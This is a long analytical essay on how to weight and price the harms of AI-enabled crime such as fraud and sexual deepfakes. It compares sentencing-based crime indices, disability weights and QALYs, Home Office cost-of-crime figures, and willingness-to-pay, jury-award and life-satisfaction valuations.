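Ashby lists a weight of 10 for most fraud, which matches a £2,500 fraud with medium culpability. An index that uses this figure for every fraud ignores differences in loss within the category. If an assessor splits fraud into several categories to be more precise, the weights will depend mainly on money.

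However, the weights rise more slowly than the losses. At high culpability, a fraud of £1 million weighs about ten times as much as a fraud of £2,500, although the loss is 400 times as large. Under these weights, 400 frauds of £2,500 count for 39 times as much as one fraud of £1 million, even though the total loss is the same. The guideline therefore gives people who lose small sums far more weight than dollar-only accounting does.

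Judges also consider distress, but only after the loss has determined the initial category. If a fraud has a serious emotional or psychological effect, the judge moves the case up a category. If the loss is minimal, the judge may move it up by more than one.

This adjustment can be large. In one recent case, an offender defrauded an 84-year-old of £1,500, and the victim was still affected more than a year later. The loss alone gave a starting point of 36 weeks, but the judge moved the case up two categories and imposed three years, and the Court of Appeal upheld the sentence in April 2026, according to KBW Chambers' *Eugene Cross represents the CPS in Court of Appeal case* (2026). An index with a standard weight of 10 for fraud would count this case as 10, although the sentence was 1,095 days. An average of actual sentences would reflect some of the victim's distress if enough such cases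 reached court.

Guidelines for other offences can base harm mainly on distress. The Sentencing Council's *Disclosing or threatening to disclose private sexual images* defines harm by the victim's distress, psychological harm and practical difficulties. For medium culpability, the starting point is a high-level community order (19 points) for limited distress, 26 weeks' custody (182 points) for very serious distress, and 12 weeks' custody (84 points) for cases in between.

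Comparing the two guidelines implies an exchange rate between financial loss and the harm of sharing a sexual image. With medium culpability, a mid-range case of sharing such an image falls between a fraud of £2,500 (10 points) and one of £12,500 (182 points). The guidelines were not designed to put a monetary value on distress, so the comparison is only a rough check on other estimates, but it does show that the courts have treated sharing these images as far from trivial.

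### Sentences measure blame as well as harm

*Fraud sentencing* (Fish, Mills and colleagues, 2022), a review for the Scottish Sentencing Council, describes seriousness as a combination of harm and culpability. Under the fraud guideline, culpability can strongly affect an offence's weight. A £2,500 fraud scores 252 points if the offender carefully targeted a vulnerable person and 2 points if it was an unplanned, one-off offence, though the victim may be equally upset in both cases.

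AI could change culpability without changing harm. Under the guideline for sexual images, little or no planning indicates lesser culpability, and typing a single request into a chatbot takes very little. If the victim suffers very serious distress, the starting point is 26 weeks at medium culpability but 12 weeks at lesser culpability. A tool that made abuse effortless could therefore reduce the average sentence while victims suffered as much as before. However, wide or public circulation indicates higher culpability, so the effect would depend on how the tool published its images.

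Sherman and colleagues use starting points for first offenders because actual sentences depend heavily on an offender's criminal record, which does not affect how much the victim was harmed. Starting points also exclude the discount for pleading guilty, which takes a third off the sentence if the plea is early. Ashby adds that judges may use prison less when prisons are overcrowded, which would lower average sentences even if the offences were just as harmful.

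Starting points can also leave out differences in harm. If an offence nearly always has an aggravating feature, such as a vulnerable victim, the usual case is worse than the starting point reflects. Intimate image abuse by a violent partner may be an example, because it is often part of a longer pattern of abuse. Average sentences would capture more of this extra harm.

### New offences have borrowed weights

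Neither kind of index can weight an offence that does not yet exist in law. In England and Wales, creating or requesting a fake intimate image of someone without their consent became a crime on 6 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Provisions regarding intimate image-related offences in Data (Use and Access) Act*. This was about a month after the surge in sexualised images on Grok. An index limited to existing crimes would have given making such an image a weight of zero in January and a positive weight in March, although the harm to victims was the same.

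A new offence may have no guideline for years. The guideline for sharing sexual images covers an offence that Parliament repealed in January 2024, so it now applies only to older cases. For the newer offences under the Online Safety Act, the Cambridge index uses the weight of a "near" offence that has a guideline.

The choice of near offence can decide the result. Suppose an AI model leads to 10,000 sexual deepfakes. If the assessor uses the weight of 10 for exposure and voyeurism, the total is 100,000 points, the same as for 10,000 ordinary frauds. Using the 84 points for a mid-range case under the older image guideline gives 840,000. Both offences resemble making and sharing a sexual deepfake in some respects, so neither choice is obviously wrong.

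ONS has the same problem. In its 2016 version, it gave libel the same weight as perjury because it had no usable sentencing data for libel. ONS reports that it updated its weights in 2021 using sentences up to March 2019. Those sentences predate today's image generators and the laws against misusing them.

Even after a law takes effect, courts may need some time to pass enough sentences for a reliable average. Police in England and Wales recorded 21,905 intimate image abuse offences between July 2021 and February 2026, according to Police Professional's *Closing the intimate image abuse gap* (2026). The domestic abuse charity Refuge, which obtained the data, says charging rates have fallen. If prosecutors charge only the clearest or most serious cases, the average sentence will reflect those cases rather than the typical offence.

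Some new laws target the tools instead of the images. The Home Office and Ministry of Justice's *Sixth Supplementary ECHR memorandum* describes a UK government proposal from February 2026 to criminalise making or supplying an intimate image generator. Supplying such a tool might be a single offence that leads to thousands of images. Multiplying that offence by its weight would not measure how many people were harmed, so an assessor would need to count the images or victims separately.

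### Offences found by companies and police

The original Cambridge index leaves out offences that come to light only because someone went looking for them. The recorded number of these offences depends on how hard the police search. If a force doubled the number of officers looking for illegal images, it would find more images, and an index that included these offences would show a rise in harm even if there were no more images than before.

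In ordinary policing, this exclusion may not matter much. In a Cambridge thesis on one police force, Bardsley found that proactive policing accounted for 8% of the total harm score over five years. Online child sexual abuse is different because technology companies find much of it by scanning files. The children in the images may be too young to report the abuse or may not know the images exist. Under the Cambridge rule, an image found by a company's scanner would not count unless someone had already reported it.

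Including every detection would cause the opposite problem. Nearly all of the 1.1 million matches that Amazon reported in 2025 were false positives. If an assessor had given each match the Cambridge weight of 91 for obscene publications, the total would have been about 100 million points, equivalent to about 18,000 homicides. The 4,376 confirmed files would have scored about the same as 73 homicides.

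Sherman and other Cambridge researchers later proposed publishing separate statistics for crimes reported by the public and crimes detected by police. That would suit AI misuse better than leaving detections out, especially if companies also reported how many files they scanned. An assessor could then tell whether a rise in detections came from a higher detection rate or only from more scanning.

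The proposal also counts reports of offences from earlier years separately. In Bardsley's data, these made up 3% of offences but 23% of the harm score, mainly because of rapes and other sexual offences. Victims of private deepfakes may discover the images years later. Adding their reports to the current year's total would make it look as if newer models had been used for older abuse.

### The case for using sentences

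Sherman and colleagues judge an index by whether it is democratic, reliable and cheap. They chose sentencing guidelines because an official body sets them under laws passed by an elected parliament. Researchers who invent their own weights have no such authority. An AI company that chose its own weights would also be suspected of picking numbers that made its model look safe. If it used published weights, anyone could check how it applied them.

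Sentence-based weights take little effort to produce because they draw on sentences and guidelines that already exist. Police can apply them to records they already keep. London's Metropolitan Police, for instance, uses the Cambridge index to help decide which suspects in violence against women and girls to focus on. Stable weights also make it easier to compare one year with the next. The Cambridge researchers kept their scores for fines partly so that police forces already using the index would not have to alter their databases.

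The democratic argument applies only within one country. Eleanor Neyroud, one of the index's creators, made a version for India by matching offences in the Indian Penal Code to the nearest English ones. The Cambridge Centre for Evidence-Based Policing calls this a temporary substitute for an index based on Indian values. People use AI models in many countries, so an assessor would have to choose one country's weights or combine several, and no electorate has approved either choice.

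ONS accepts that sentences may leave out much of the harm crime does to people. It has built a separate database that groups data on harm under headings such as physical injury, emotional harm and invasion of privacy, without combining them into a single score. Ashby still considers both indices better than a simple count of offences, and finds no general reason to prefer one over the other.

Where the Cambridge and ONS indexes disagree, an assessor can calculate the result with both sets of weights. Blackmail weighs 37 times as much as harassment on the Cambridge index and 21 times as much on the ONS index, so a conclusion that depends only on blackmail being much more serious is fairly secure. If a conclusion depends on whether fraud is worse than stalking, the weights are not enough to support it, and the assessor needs evidence from victims.

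## Measuring distress as lost health

Health economists measure illness as lost time in good health. On their scale, losing a tenth of one's health for a year is as bad as losing all of it for about five weeks. Assessors can use the same scale to compare a broken rib with months of anxiety after a fraud. The UK Home Office uses it to estimate what crime costs society, and publishes enough of its inputs for an assessor to trace the figures for distress.

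### Disability weights and lost years

A disability weight rates the severity of a health condition from 0 (full health) to 1 (as bad as death). A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is one year in full health or the equivalent longer time in worse health. Someone who lives five years with a condition weighted 0.2 gets four QALYs and loses one.

A disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, measures the loss directly:

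DALYs = years of life lost to early death + years lived with disability

years lived with disability = number of people × disability weight × years with the condition

The Global Burden of Disease study, an international project that compares the harm from diseases and injuries, reports its results in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* puts the world total for 2023 at 2.80 billion DALYs, with 1.81 billion from early deaths and 990 million from time in poor health. The three largest causes of time in poor health were low back pain, depressive disorders and anxiety disorders.

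For a harm that does not kill, a lost QALY and a DALY are nearly interchangeable. The Home Office takes disability weights from the Global Burden of Disease study and calls the result a loss of QALYs. The main difference is that researchers who calculate QALYs often ask people what they would give up to avoid a condition, such as some years of life, whereas researchers for the Global Burden of Disease study ask them which person is healthier.

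### How paired comparisons become weights

*Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (Salomon, Vos and colleagues, 2012) describes the method. Respondents read short, plain-language descriptions of two imaginary people with different conditions and chose the healthier one. Interviewers surveyed people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and anyone could answer a version online. *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues, 2015) added respondents from Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden, bringing the total to about 61,000.

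The researchers inferred how far apart two conditions are from how much people disagreed about them. In simplified form, the statistical model is:

share who think A is healthier than B = Φ(severity of B − severity of A)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any difference in severity into a share between 0 and 1. If respondents split evenly, the two conditions are equally severe. The conditions are one unit apart if 84% choose A, and about two units apart if 98% do.

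These distances do not show where death lies on the scale. To find out, the researchers asked some online respondents to compare health programmes. If people thought that preventing 1,000 deaths did as much good as preventing 5,000 lifelong cases of an illness (invented numbers), the illness would have a weight of about 0.2. These questions covered only 30 conditions. The European respondents' answers to similar questions did not seem valid, so the 2015 weights still rely on the earlier online survey, in which 93% of participants had higher education and 44% lived in the United States. The ranking of conditions therefore has much broader support than their position relative to death, and any money value depends on both.

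The weights for anxiety and depression are as follows.

| Condition | Disability weight | 95% uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety disorder, mild | 0.030 | 0.018 to 0.046 |
| Anxiety disorder, moderate | 0.133 | 0.091 to 0.186 |
| Anxiety disorder, severe | 0.523 | 0.362 to 0.677 |
| Depressive episode, mild | 0.145 | 0.099 to 0.209 |
| Depressive episode, moderate | 0.396 | 0.267 to 0.531 |
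| Depressive episode, severe | 0.658 | 0.477 to 0.807 |

On this scale, moderate anxiety is, while it lasts, slightly worse than a broken rib, which has a weight of 0.103. Severe anxiety weighs about 17 times as much as mild anxiety, so an assessor who puts victims in the wrong severity group will make a much larger error than the uncertainty intervals allow for.

Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) has no weight of its own among the 235 conditions. The study's definition of anxiety disorders includes the diagnostic code for PTSD, according to *Global, Regional, and National Trends in the Burden of Anxiety Disorders*, so a case takes one of the three anxiety weights. The study's estimate of how many anxiety cases are mild, moderate or severe comes from a single Australian survey in 1997, according to *Grading disorder severity and averted burden by access to treatment* (Santomauro, Purcell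 and colleagues, 2023). The 1997 survey is a poor guide to how severe trauma is among victims of sexual extortion today, so choosing among the weights is difficult.

### The Home Office formula

The Home Office calculates the cost of each type of harm from an offence and adds them up:

cost of a harm = likelihood × loss in quality of life × duration in years × value of a life year

The likelihood is the share of victims who suffer the harm, usually taken from the Crime Survey for England and Wales, in which victims report whether they were anxious, for example. The loss in quality of life is a disability weight from the 2015 study, so members of the public in other countries determine how much that anxiety counts. A year in full health is worth £70,000 in 2022 prices (the next section covers the origin of this figure).

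The Home Office used to value burglary, theft and other non-violent crime by asking victims how much money would compensate them. In *The economic and social costs of crime*, Heeks, Reed and colleagues (2018) switched to the formula for all offences because victims are unlikely to know the money value of their long-term distress, and the formula only requires them to report what they felt.

For fraud, the Home Office counts three emotions and matches each to a health condition. Haslam and colleagues list the inputs for 2019 to 2020.

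| What the victim reports | Matched condition | Assumed duration | Healthy days lost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | Mild anxiety disorder | 15 months | 14 | £2,620 |
| Depression | Mild depressive episode | 2 months | 9 | £1,700 |
| Anxiety or panic attacks | Moderate anxiety disorder | 2 months | 8 | £1,550 |

In that year, 7% of frauds led to fear, 4% to depression and 8% to anxiety or panic attacks. The average emotional harm per fraud is then:

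(7% × £2,620) + (4% × £1,700) + (8% × £1,550) = £375

The published figure is £360, and the difference is due to rounding in the percentages. Fear has the lowest disability weight of the three but accounts for about half of the total, because the Home Office assumes it lasts more than seven times as long as the others.

### Three days of health per fraud

The newest figures come from Cornwell and Watkins (2026), in *Economic and social cost of fraud 2023 to 2024*. They estimate that fraud against individuals in England and Wales cost £9.2 billion in the year to March 2024, or £2,884 per incident. Most of that is the cost of harm to victims.

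| Consequence of fraud against individuals | Cost per incident | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Financial loss | £1,008 | £3.2 billion |
| Emotional harm | £613 | £1.9 billion |
| Lost output | £355 | £1.1 billion |
| Health services | £279 | £0.9 billion |

The rest is spending on preventing and responding to fraud. The report describes the £1,008 as an average over frauds in which the victim lost money, but its totals imply that all four amounts are averages over the same 3.2 million frauds, so they can be compared with each other.

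Dividing £613 by £70,000 gives 0.0088 years of full health, or about three days. This is an average across victims. Based on the 2019 to 2020 percentages, at least 81% of frauds caused none of the three emotions and so count as zero. A victim who suffered all three would lose about 31 days of full health, worth almost £5,900.

The estimate adds 61p for distress to every £1 that fraudsters take. If an AI model led to 100,000 more frauds of the average kind, an assessor who counted only stolen money would report £101 million of harm and miss another £61 million. The average would not suit every model. Cornwell and Watkins lacked the data to separate types of fraud, so their estimate assigns the same £613 for distress to a year-long romance fraud as to a fake online shop.

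Inflation alone doesn't explain the rise from £360 to £613, since prices rose by about 19% between the two years. Either more victims reported these emotions or another input changed. An assessor comparing the two figures could mistake a change in the inputs for evidence that AI had made fraud more distressing.

The estimate for businesses includes no emotional harm. An employee tricked by a cloned voice into sending away the company's money may feel terrible, but Cornwell and Watkins found no evidence on which to base a figure.

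### Other offences

Haslam and colleagues apply the same method to other offences. Their figures, in 2019 to 2020 prices, are averages per offence and include offences not reported to the police.

| Offence against individuals | Property or money lost | Physical and emotional harm | Lost output | Health services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of a vehicle | £13,830 | £590 | £290 | £250 |
| Burglary of a home | £3,080 | £1,420 | £580 | £430 |
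| Fraud | £840 | £360 | £260 | £140 |
| Cybercrime (viruses and hacking) | £60 | £270 | £180 | £90 |
| Sexual offences other than rape | None | £4,210 | £990 | £400 |
| Rape | None | £26,340 | £10,730 | £990 |

The harm to cybercrime victims is valued at four and a half times the money they lose. Ranking the offences in the table by property loss alone would put car theft first and give rape no weight, although one rape counts as much as about 45 car thefts when offences are measured by harm to the victim.

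Physical and emotional harm makes up 47% of the total cost of the crimes against individuals that Haslam and colleagues cover, and lost or damaged property makes up 12%. Dubourg, Hamed and Thorns (2005) reported similar shares of 50% and 10% in *The economic and social costs of crime against individuals and households 2003/04*, using the older method for non-violent crime. For crimes against businesses, property accounts for more of the cost (38%) than harm to people (17%).

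Most of the harm is emotional, even in violent crime. Heeks and colleagues estimate that in 2015 to 2016, violence with injury caused £8,060 of emotional harm per offence and only £180 of physical harm. A broken bone and moderate anxiety have similar weights, but the Home Office assumes that the bone heals in six weeks and that anxiety after violence lasts three years.

The harm figures have also been more stable than the rest of the calculation. The Home Office's *Economic and social cost of crime* (May 2026), a set of revised unit costs, kept the harm figure for rape at £26,340 but lowered the total from £48,000 to £42,200, because a new survey of police activity gave a much lower cost for police time.

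That sum depends heavily on rare but lasting effects. Heeks and colleagues assume that 1.8% of rape victims develop a drug problem, 2.3% an alcohol problem and 5% an eating disorder, each for five years. These harms affect at most 9% of victims but add about £9,600 to the average. The calculations for fraud and other sexual offences include no comparable effects.

This omission could matter a great deal for sexual extortion, which researchers have linked to some suicides. The Home Office values the life lost in an average homicide at £2.2 million. If one victim in 5,000 died by suicide (an invented rate), the deaths would add about £450 per offence, more than all the emotional harm in the 2019 to 2020 figure for fraud.

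### Choosing a figure for image abuse

The Home Office has no separate unit cost for intimate image abuse. The nearest category is sexual offences other than rape, at £4,210, but an assessor who uses that figure also accepts its assumptions about how long the harm lasts.

The Home Office sorts offences into three groups and assumes that depression and anxiety last longest after violent offences, while fear lasts 15 months in every group. The following table uses the likelihoods for sexual offences other than rape throughout (23% for fear, 8% for depression and 18% for anxiety) and varies only the durations.

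| Group of offences | Depression lasts | Anxiety lasts | Emotional harm per offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent, such as fraud and hacking | 2 months | 2 months | About £1,000 |
| In between, such as robbery and other sexual offences | 7 months | 19 months | About £3,700 |
| Violent, such as rape and violence with injury | 12 months | 3 years | About £6,400 |

(The middle figure is about £500 below the published £4,210. Rounding and a few physical injuries explain only part of the gap.)

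A sexual deepfake could go in the non-violent group because it involves no physical contact, or in the violent group because its effects could last as long as those of violence. The image can reappear for years, whereas a stolen card number is useless once the bank cancels the card. The choice of group changes the result by a factor of six, and no study of deepfake victims shows which is right.

Estimating the harm requires evidence on how long victims suffer as well as how many do. If the 33% of victims who reported harm to their mental health in the survey by Umbach and colleagues all had moderate anxiety, the average harm per victim would be about £500 for anxiety lasting two months and £4,800 for anxiety lasting 19 months. A survey that asked victims when they had last felt anxious about the images would narrow that range more than another survey of how common the abuse is.

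### Old durations and missing children

Cornwell and Watkins cite a 2005 study of violent crime for their durations. Haslam and colleagues, who describe the same method in more detail, take the duration of fear from a 1994 study and the durations of depression and anxiety after fraud from a 2007 one. The £613 figure fits these shorter durations better, because the violent-crime durations, combined with the 2019 to 2020 likelihoods, would put emotional harm at about £2,800 per fraud.

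All of these studies predate today's online fraud and generative AI. They may still be accurate if people recover from fear about as quickly as they did in 1994, but victims then did not carry phones on which offenders could contact them again. The formula also assumes that distress stays constant until it ends, which probably understates it in the first weeks and overstates it in the last months.

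The fraud and cybercrime figures leave out victims under 16 because the survey does not ask children about these offences. For sexual offences, Haslam and colleagues include children by extrapolating from the ages of victims in police records. They estimate that about 907,000 of the 1.88 million sexual offences other than rape (48%) had a victim under 16.

The total assumes that those children are as likely as adults to suffer distress, and that it lasts as long. Heeks and colleagues acknowledge that some crimes may affect children more or less than adults, but they found too little evidence to estimate the difference. The assumption matters more for AI misuse than for most crime, because many known victims of sexual extortion and school deepfakes are teenagers.

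### Shame, trust and control have no weight

The formula can count only harms that have both a disability weight and a duration. Haslam and colleagues leave out several emotions that the Crime Survey records, such as shock, because these emotions lack one or both. They expect the effect of shock to be small, which is reasonable for a feeling that passes in a day or two.

Treating distress as a health condition is less reasonable for the loss of confidence or feeling of vulnerability that followed about 16% of frauds in the year to March 2025, twice the share that led to anxiety in the 2019 to 2020 figures. These harms have no matching health condition, and neither do shame, lost trust or losing control over who sees one's body. If a girl stops speaking in class because other pupils have seen a fake nude of her, the harm counts as zero unless she also reports fear, depression or anxiety.

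Researchers could write a description of such a person and ask the public to compare her with people who have other conditions. The answers would depend heavily on the wording. The 2012 weight for complete hearing loss was 0.033. Salomon and colleagues then revised the description of the same hearing loss to mention that the person has difficulty communicating and relating to others, and the weight rose to 0.215.

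That result suggests that paired comparisons can capture social harm if the description includes it. It also means that whoever writes the description of a deepfake victim strongly influences the resulting weight. Mentioning that her classmates have seen the image, or that she has stopped going out, could raise the weight several times over.

The judgements also vary between countries. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* repeated the method with 37,318 people in Japan and found that 24% of the comparable weights differed from the global ones by more than a factor of two, although the overall ranking was very similar. Shame over sexual images probably varies more between cultures than the severity of a broken leg does, so a single global weight for that shame would be harder to defend.

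The assumption that a condition's relative severity does not depend on how long it lasts has held up fairly well. Some respondents imagined that the two conditions they were comparing lasted a week, others imagined that they lasted a lifetime, and both groups gave almost the same relative severities (a correlation of 0.98). Assessors can therefore use one weight for short and long episodes. Multiplying that weight by duration also assumes that ten years of anxiety are ten times as bad as one (apart from a discount for later years), which the test does not establish.

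### Whether ordinary distress is a loss of health

The Home Office gives fear after a crime the weight of a mild anxiety disorder, although people who are afraid are not necessarily ill. It also treats a survey respondent who mentions depression as having a mild depressive episode, without a clinical examination. Some of these respondents will have felt low for a weekend, and others may have severe depression, which has more than four times the weight of mild depression.

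One argument against counting ordinary distress as lost health is that fear and anger are normal reactions to being robbed or deceived. Someone who feels nothing after losing their savings is not obviously healthier than someone who lies awake over it. Counting ordinary distress would also let very common, very mild reactions dominate the total, as fear already does in the fraud figure.

On the other hand, disability weights have no threshold between health and illness. Weeks of broken sleep and constant worry make someone's life worse whether or not they qualify for a diagnosis. The Global Burden of Disease study gives a weight of 0.012 to a condition that consists only of worry about a diagnosis, without any symptoms. If fear after fraud had that weight instead of 0.030, its share of the 2019 to 2020 figure would fall from £183 to about £74, and total emotional harm would fall from £375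 to about £265.

That seems a better lower estimate than leaving fear out, though it is imprecise. The weight for worry about a diagnosis was 0.054 in the 2012 study, before the researchers revised the description and added new respondents.

A deeper difficulty is that the study deliberately measures lost health rather than lost welfare, which would include everything that makes a person's life go worse. The same illness can ruin one person and barely inconvenience another who has insurance and a supportive family. Salomon and colleagues argue that public policy and international law give health a special status, and that people in different societies are more likely to agree about health than about welfare.

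The drawback of this choice is visible in the weight for infertility, which was 0.18 in an earlier version of the study and fell to about 0.01 in 2012. Infertility can cause years of grief, but when respondents are asked which of two people is healthier, many would probably not regard someone who cannot have children as unhealthy. Similarly, they might agree that something terrible has happened to a woman whose intimate images are online, but still call her healthy.

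Disability weights therefore suit the part of the harm that shows up as anxiety, depression, lost sleep or withdrawal from other people, but not the violation itself, especially if the victim never learns of it. An assessor could separately report the lost health and the number of people whose images offenders used without consent.

### Counting the same harm twice

Lost output consists of the time victims take off work and their reduced productivity after they return. The Home Office has no data on the reduced productivity, so it uses the disability weights again. Moderate anxiety has a weight of 0.133, so the Home Office assumes that a fraud victim with moderate anxiety gets 13.3% less work done for two months.

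The same weight therefore raises the estimates of both emotional harm and lost output. This is double counting only if the value of lost health already includes lost work. Haslam and colleagues assume that it does not, citing a 2013 study that found any overlap to be negligible. The question used in the Global Burden of Disease study supports this assumption to some extent, because people judging which of two strangers is healthier have little reason to think about wages. But this does not settle whether the £70,000 value of a healthy year includes the value of being able to work.

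An assessor can limit the possible error by removing reduced productivity, which may be double counted. It makes up roughly £130 of the £260 in lost output from fraud in 2019 to 2020, and about £7,900 of the £10,730 from rape. Even if all of it were double counting, the total cost of a rape would fall by less than a fifth, from £42,200 to about £34,300.

The formula can also double count within emotional harm. It adds the three emotions as if they were separate conditions, so a victim who reports both fear and anxiety counts as having both a mild and a moderate anxiety disorder. Counting only the more severe disorder would lower the estimate, but that requires knowing how many victims reported both emotions.

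The figure for health services, £279 per fraud, depends on the same survey answers. The Home Office assumes 25 hours of counselling for each victim with anxiety, 20 for each with depression and 2 for each with fear. Cornwell and Watkins acknowledge that there is no specific evidence on how many fraud victims seek counselling. The £279 is an estimate of the treatment that victims might need, not of what the health service spent.

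The estimates for emotional harm, reduced productivity and health services therefore all depend on the survey's figure for how many victims were anxious, so they are not independent evidence. If that figure is too high, all three estimates will be too. An assessor who tests a lower rate of anxiety should change it in all three, and should not count the £279 as a financial loss when comparing such losses with distress.

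## Putting a money value on suffering

The Home Office's figure of £613 for the distress caused by an average fraud depends on its price of £70,000 for a year of full health. Halving that price would halve the figure. Economists have three main ways of putting a price on suffering. They ask people what they would pay to prevent an offence, study what juries award victims, or calculate how much extra income would offset the harm.

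### What people say they would pay

In the summer of 2000, interviewers telephoned 1,300 American adults and asked each about three types of crime. For example, they described a local programme that had prevented one in ten burglaries and asked whether the respondent's household would pay a certain amount each year to continue it. The first amount was a random figure between $25 and $200, which the interviewer then raised by $25 after a yes or lowered by $25 after a no.

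Cohen, Rust and Steen (2003), in *Measuring Public Perceptions of Appropriate Prison Sentences*, estimated from the answers that the average household would pay at least $83 a year for 10% fewer burglaries. They converted this into a value per crime:

value per crime = payment per household × number of households ÷ crimes prevented

$83 × 103 million ÷ 371,197 = about $23,000

The same calculation gave $60,000 for a serious assault, $225,000 for a rape or sexual assault and $9.1 million for a murder. The later journal version, *Willingness to Pay for Crime Control Programs* (2004), has slightly higher figures, including $70,000 for a serious assault and $237,000 for a rape or sexual assault.

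Most of the gap between the values for burglary and murder comes from the number of crimes, rather than from how much worse the public considers murder. Households would pay $138 for 10% fewer murders, only 1.7 times what they would pay for 10% fewer burglaries. Because there are roughly 240 times as many burglaries, the value per murder is about 400 times the value per burglary. Respondents had to guess how many crimes the programme would prevent, because the question did not include this number.

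Later research gives more reason for doubt. *Influence of Scope, Frames, and Extreme Willingness to Pay Responses* reports that the size of the reduction in crime did not clearly affect how much people offered, and that a few very large answers strongly affected the results. If people offer $100 for a 10% reduction and also for a 20% reduction, the value per crime is half as large for the 20% reduction. That study let people name any amount, which tends to produce more extreme answers than the yes-or-no questions used by Cohen and colleagues. The order of the values is more dependable. In *Willingness to pay for crime reduction*, which covers six countries in the Americas, people in every country offered more to reduce the more serious crimes.

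Researchers could use this method for sexual deepfakes without having to find any victims, but the value per deepfake would depend on how many deepfakes there are. Suppose US households would pay an average of $100 a year for 10% fewer deepfakes. The value per deepfake would be about $103,000 if the reduction prevented 100,000 of them, and about $10,300 if it prevented a million. Nobody knows the number of deepfakes well enough to choose between those figures.

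### What juries award

American juries regularly put a price on suffering when victims sue. Cohen's *Pain, Suffering, and Jury Awards* (1988) combined crime victims' injury rates with jury awards in accident cases. In the National Institute of Justice's *Victim Costs and Consequences* (1996), Ted Miller, Mark Cohen and Brian Wiersema used awards to crime victims themselves. They collected 1,106 awards and settlements for assault and 361 for rape. Few violent offenders have enough money to be worth suing, so many of the victims had sued someone else for negligence, such as a business with poor security.

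The researchers used only compensation for pain, suffering and lost quality of life, and excluded punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant. Cases that reach court are not typical, so they could not just average the awards. They estimated how awards varied with the victim's medical costs, lost wages, injuries and personal characteristics, then used this to predict what a jury would award the victims in a national crime survey.

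On average, a rape cost $5,100 in medical care, lost work and other tangible losses, and $81,400 in suffering. For assaults, including attempts, the figures were $1,550 and $7,800, according to a summary by the Office of Justice Programs. The tangible costs of all rapes in the US were about $7.5 billion a year, roughly the same as for burglary. With suffering included, the total for rape was $127 billion a year, far more than for burglary.

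Jury awards are not a very consistent measure of suffering. *Victimisation, Wellbeing and Compensation* (Johnston, Shields and Suziedelyte, 2018) cites a finding that the severity of the injury explains only 40% of the variation in awards, and that the rest may partly reflect factors such as the victim's race or attractiveness. The law can also reduce what a victim receives. *The Importance of Civil Justice to Sexual Assault Survivors* describes a case in which an Ohio jury awarded $3.6 million to a girl whose pastor had raped her when she was 15, but a state law cut the part for non-economic harm to $350,000. A researcher who recorded payments instead of verdicts would get a much lower value for the same suffering.

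As a check, the National Institute of Justice study repeated the calculation using doctors' ratings of how much each injury limits a person, and the total for lost quality of life fell by only 6%. Although the totals were close, the juries' values were lower than those based on doctors' ratings for victims who went to hospital, and higher for others who needed medical treatment.

### How much money would offset the harm

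The third method uses people's ratings of their own lives, so nobody has to name a price. Johnston and colleagues used an annual survey in which the same Australians rate their satisfaction with their lives from 0 to 10 and report whether they have been victims of physical violence. Comparing each person's answers across years keeps lasting differences between victims and other people from being mistaken for effects of violence. Violence in the past year lowered satisfaction by 0.40 points for women and 0.30 for men, and most of the effect had gone a year later.

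They then estimated how much satisfaction rose after a windfall, such as a lottery win or an inheritance, worth A$48,400 on average:

compensation = (total fall in satisfaction after violence ÷ total rise after a windfall) × A$48,400

Both totals cover several years and give slightly less weight to later years. The fall was about 1.8 times the rise, so the compensation was A$87,900 (A$101,800 for women and A$79,300 for men).

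This method can detect harm that disability weights miss. For women, reduced satisfaction with their safety accounted for A$50,700 of the compensation, and reduced satisfaction with their health for only A$17,900. A similar survey of deepfake victims might detect lost trust or a fear of going to school, but it would need hundreds of victims and, like other surveys, would miss those who never find out about the deepfakes.

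The main weakness is the estimate of how much money raises satisfaction. When Johnston and colleagues used ordinary changes in household income instead of windfalls, the compensation rose to nearly A$2 million. Ordinary income has only a weak measured effect on satisfaction, and dividing by that small effect gives a large result. Two other teams used the same survey to value the effect of violent crime on mental health. One multiplied a small loss of health by a fixed value per healthy year and got US$928. The other calculated the income needed to offset the loss and got A$463,533. The gap is mostly due to how the researchers converted harm into money, so it is weak evidence of how badly the victims suffered.

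### Official values for a life and a healthy year

Governments often use one standard value so that departments don't have to repeat this research for every policy. For deaths, they use the value of a statistical life:

value of a statistical life = payment per person ÷ reduction in each person's risk of death

If 100,000 people would each pay $30 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $3 million to prevent one expected death. Researchers estimate these amounts from surveys or from real choices, such as how much extra pay workers accept for dangerous jobs. The current US figure for preventing one expected death is $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). The department updates the figure for inflation and growth in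 real incomes.

Most misuse harms do not kill, so an assessor also needs a value for a year of health. One way to get it is to divide the value of preventing a death by the number of healthy years the death would take away. The UK's figure grew out of research on what people would pay for safer roads. It is currently £70,000 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY) in 2020–21 prices, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Cost Benefit Analysis* (2025). The Home Office once applied such research directly to crime when Brand and Price (2000), in an earlier edition of *The economic and social costs of crime*, valued victims' suffering using what people would pay to avoid road accidents.

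Even within one country, the official value depends on its purpose. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should government choose between different life saving policy options* (2025) notes that NICE, which advises England's health service on what treatments to fund, generally used £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. NICE has to consider what else a limited health budget could buy, whereas the £70,000 is meant to reflect how much people value their health. At £30,000 per QALY, the distress from an average fraud would be valued at about £263 instead of £613.

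US values are higher. *Incidence and Costs of Personal and Property Crimes in the USA, 2017* (Miller, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) estimates that victims lost 10.9 million QALYs to crime and values this loss at $1.95 trillion, or about $179,000 per QALY. It puts the total cost of crime at $2.6 trillion. Miller says in PR Newswire's *Yearly Cost of Crime in US $2.6 Trillion* that the total would be $3.4 trillion at the values federal regulators typically use, which implies about $255,000 per QALY. An assessor who took the harm of fraud from a UK source and the harm of assault from a US one would make assault look at least twice as bad relative to fraud, simply because the two countries value a QALY differently.

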